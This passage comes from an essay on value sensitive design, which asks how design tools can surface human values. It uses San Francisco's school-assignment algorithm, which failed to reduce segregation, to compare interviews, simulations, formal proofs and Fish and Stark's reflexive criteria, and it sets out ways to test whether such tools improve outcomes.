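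Families without the priority ranked 11.6 schools on average, while those with it ranked 5.5. White families ranked 16.5. Robertson and colleagues suggest that more advantaged families may have put more effort into strategy, but they acknowledge that a family almost certain to get its first choice has little reason to research eleven others.

The study has two weaknesses. The district's figures show that segregation rose while the algorithm was in use, but not how much it would have risen under another system. The interviews also leave out most of the people the policy was supposed to help. Of the 12 parents who answered a survey about their background, one had a low income, none was Black, and all lived in households where someone had a bachelor's degree. The application records cover a much wider group, but they don't show why a family left a school off its list.

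### Which tool could have caught the failure early

The designers needed to know how real families would choose to see when values would conflict. A longer list of values would have added little, since equity and transparency were already among the district's goals.

Interviews with parents who had no car, worked long hours or spoke little English would probably have been the quickest way to find the barriers. A researcher can get answers like the parent's remark about the hill by naming a specific school and asking, "Could your child go there?" A value scenario about such a family might have prompted that question. So might value sensitive design's starter list, which includes universal usability, meaning that everyone can use a system successfully. But designers seem to overlook that value. According to *Toward a Clearer Process*, none of the 37 AI studies, including the San Francisco study,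 addressed it.

The district needed a simulation to find out how far thousands of separate choices would segregate the schools, because interviews couldn't have shown this. It had used various systems of school choice for decades before 2011, so it may already have had enough past applications to run the new algorithm on real rankings and count the pupils of each group at each school. An agent-based model could then have tested the effects of free buses or better information for families. But a modeller who assumed that every family ranks schools by test scores would have repeated the designers' mistake and predicted integrated schools.

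The designers had used only one tool thoroughly, formal proof, and nothing in the case contradicts the proof. Parents tried to game the system because they didn't know or believe that gaming it was pointless. The proof also covers only a single run of the algorithm, whereas dissatisfied families could enter later rounds, stay on waiting lists into the school year, visit the enrolment office repeatedly or leave for private schools. Parents with time and money could do more of this.

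Picking the right tool is easy once the answer is known. A fairer test would give several teams the district's plans from before 2011 and ask each to predict the problems using a different tool, with one team only discussing the plans. This would avoid the flaw in the sealed-list test, because the system has already run and the teams couldn't prevent the problems they predicted. The teams would have to include people who hadn't heard of the case. A language model would be harder to test this way, since its training text may well include the story.

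### Fish and Stark's criteria for formal models

*Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* (Fish and Stark, 2021) offers criteria for judging a mathematical model that is supposed to represent a value. The first two are that the model should bear a reasonable relation to the value and that people should use it for a purpose that supports that value. A measure of segregation could meet the first criterion and fail the second if parents used it to avoid integrated schools.

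They then propose four "reflexive values", which are aims for the modelling process itself. Reflexive here means that designers examine their own choices as well as the object they are making. Each aim can be turned into a question about San Francisco:

| Reflexive value | A question for the district | What the case suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Value fidelity | Does the right to apply anywhere capture what equity means? | Only for families that can reach the schools and have time to compare them |
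| Appropriate accuracy | Does the model describe families well enough for this purpose? | No, because it treats a ranking as a free and informed choice |
| Value legibility | Can parents see which values the system serves, and how? | No, since many thought that the results were mostly random |
| Value contestation | Can people challenge how the district defined and ranked its values? | A family could ask for another school, but this left the rules as they were |

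You need the last question to see that the district gave families several ways to appeal, but all of them concerned one child's place. A parent who thought equity required free buses, or that a school should tackle racism before recruiting more Black pupils, needed to influence the policy rather than the next round of assignments.

The answers to these four questions still depend on who gives them. An economist in 2011 could have said that the right to apply anywhere captures equity very well, that families know their own preferences, and that anyone can read the algorithm's rules. A parent without a car would have disagreed with the first answer. If only designers answer the questions, they could confirm the assumptions the questions are meant to test.

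Fish and Stark also draw on a critique of value sensitive design by JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves, who object to the idea that designers can first identify a value and then apply it. They suggest treating a value as a hypothesis about what would improve a situation. For San Francisco, one hypothesis would be that giving underserved children priority gets them into schools with more resources. The district could have checked this against enrolment records after the first year, and might then have decided in less than seven years that the system had failed.

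### Longer lists, changed designs and better outcomes

People who say that a discovery tool "works" may mean that it produces a longer list of values, that it changes the design, or that it leaves the people affected better off. Each claim needs a different comparison:

| Claim | A suitable comparison | The evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The tool finds more values | Ask a similar group a plain question about possible harms | Students had more ideas when they answered ethical questions, but the study lacked this comparison |
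| The tool changes the design | Give the same brief to teams with and without the tool | Several teams dropped or revised features, but none worked alongside a comparable team without the tool |
| People are better off | Follow the people affected, in places with and without the resulting design | The Wikipedia project measured effects in use, but didn't isolate what the discovery tools contributed |

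Most of the evidence concerns the first two claims. A changed design is a more useful result than a recorded value, because a team can write down a value and then ignore it. For example, the OneBusAway team gave up its plan to publish drivers' punctuality records, which probably spared the drivers some harm. But nobody measured what riders lost without the records, or whether drivers would have faced the discipline they feared.

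Winkler proposes rating the ethical and innovative potential of a system's written requirements, so that researchers can compare frameworks without building a final product. This would make parallel trials practical, and a framework that produces poor requirements is unlikely to produce good software. But reviewers would still be judging a plan. In 2011, for example, they would probably have given high marks to a requirement that underserved children get priority at popular schools.

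Measuring outcomes needn't be very expensive if an organisation introduces a system gradually. A company could install TrayCheck in ten schools chosen at random from twenty and wait a year before installing it in the others. During that year, researchers could compare how often pupils share food, how cooks feel about their jobs and how many allergic reactions occur in the two groups. To test the discovery tool as well as the product, they would need a third group of schools using a version of TrayCheck designed without the tool.

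The choice of which outcome to measure matters as much as the comparison. If San Francisco had measured success by the share of underserved children who got their first choice, it would have reported 96% and had no reason to redesign anything.
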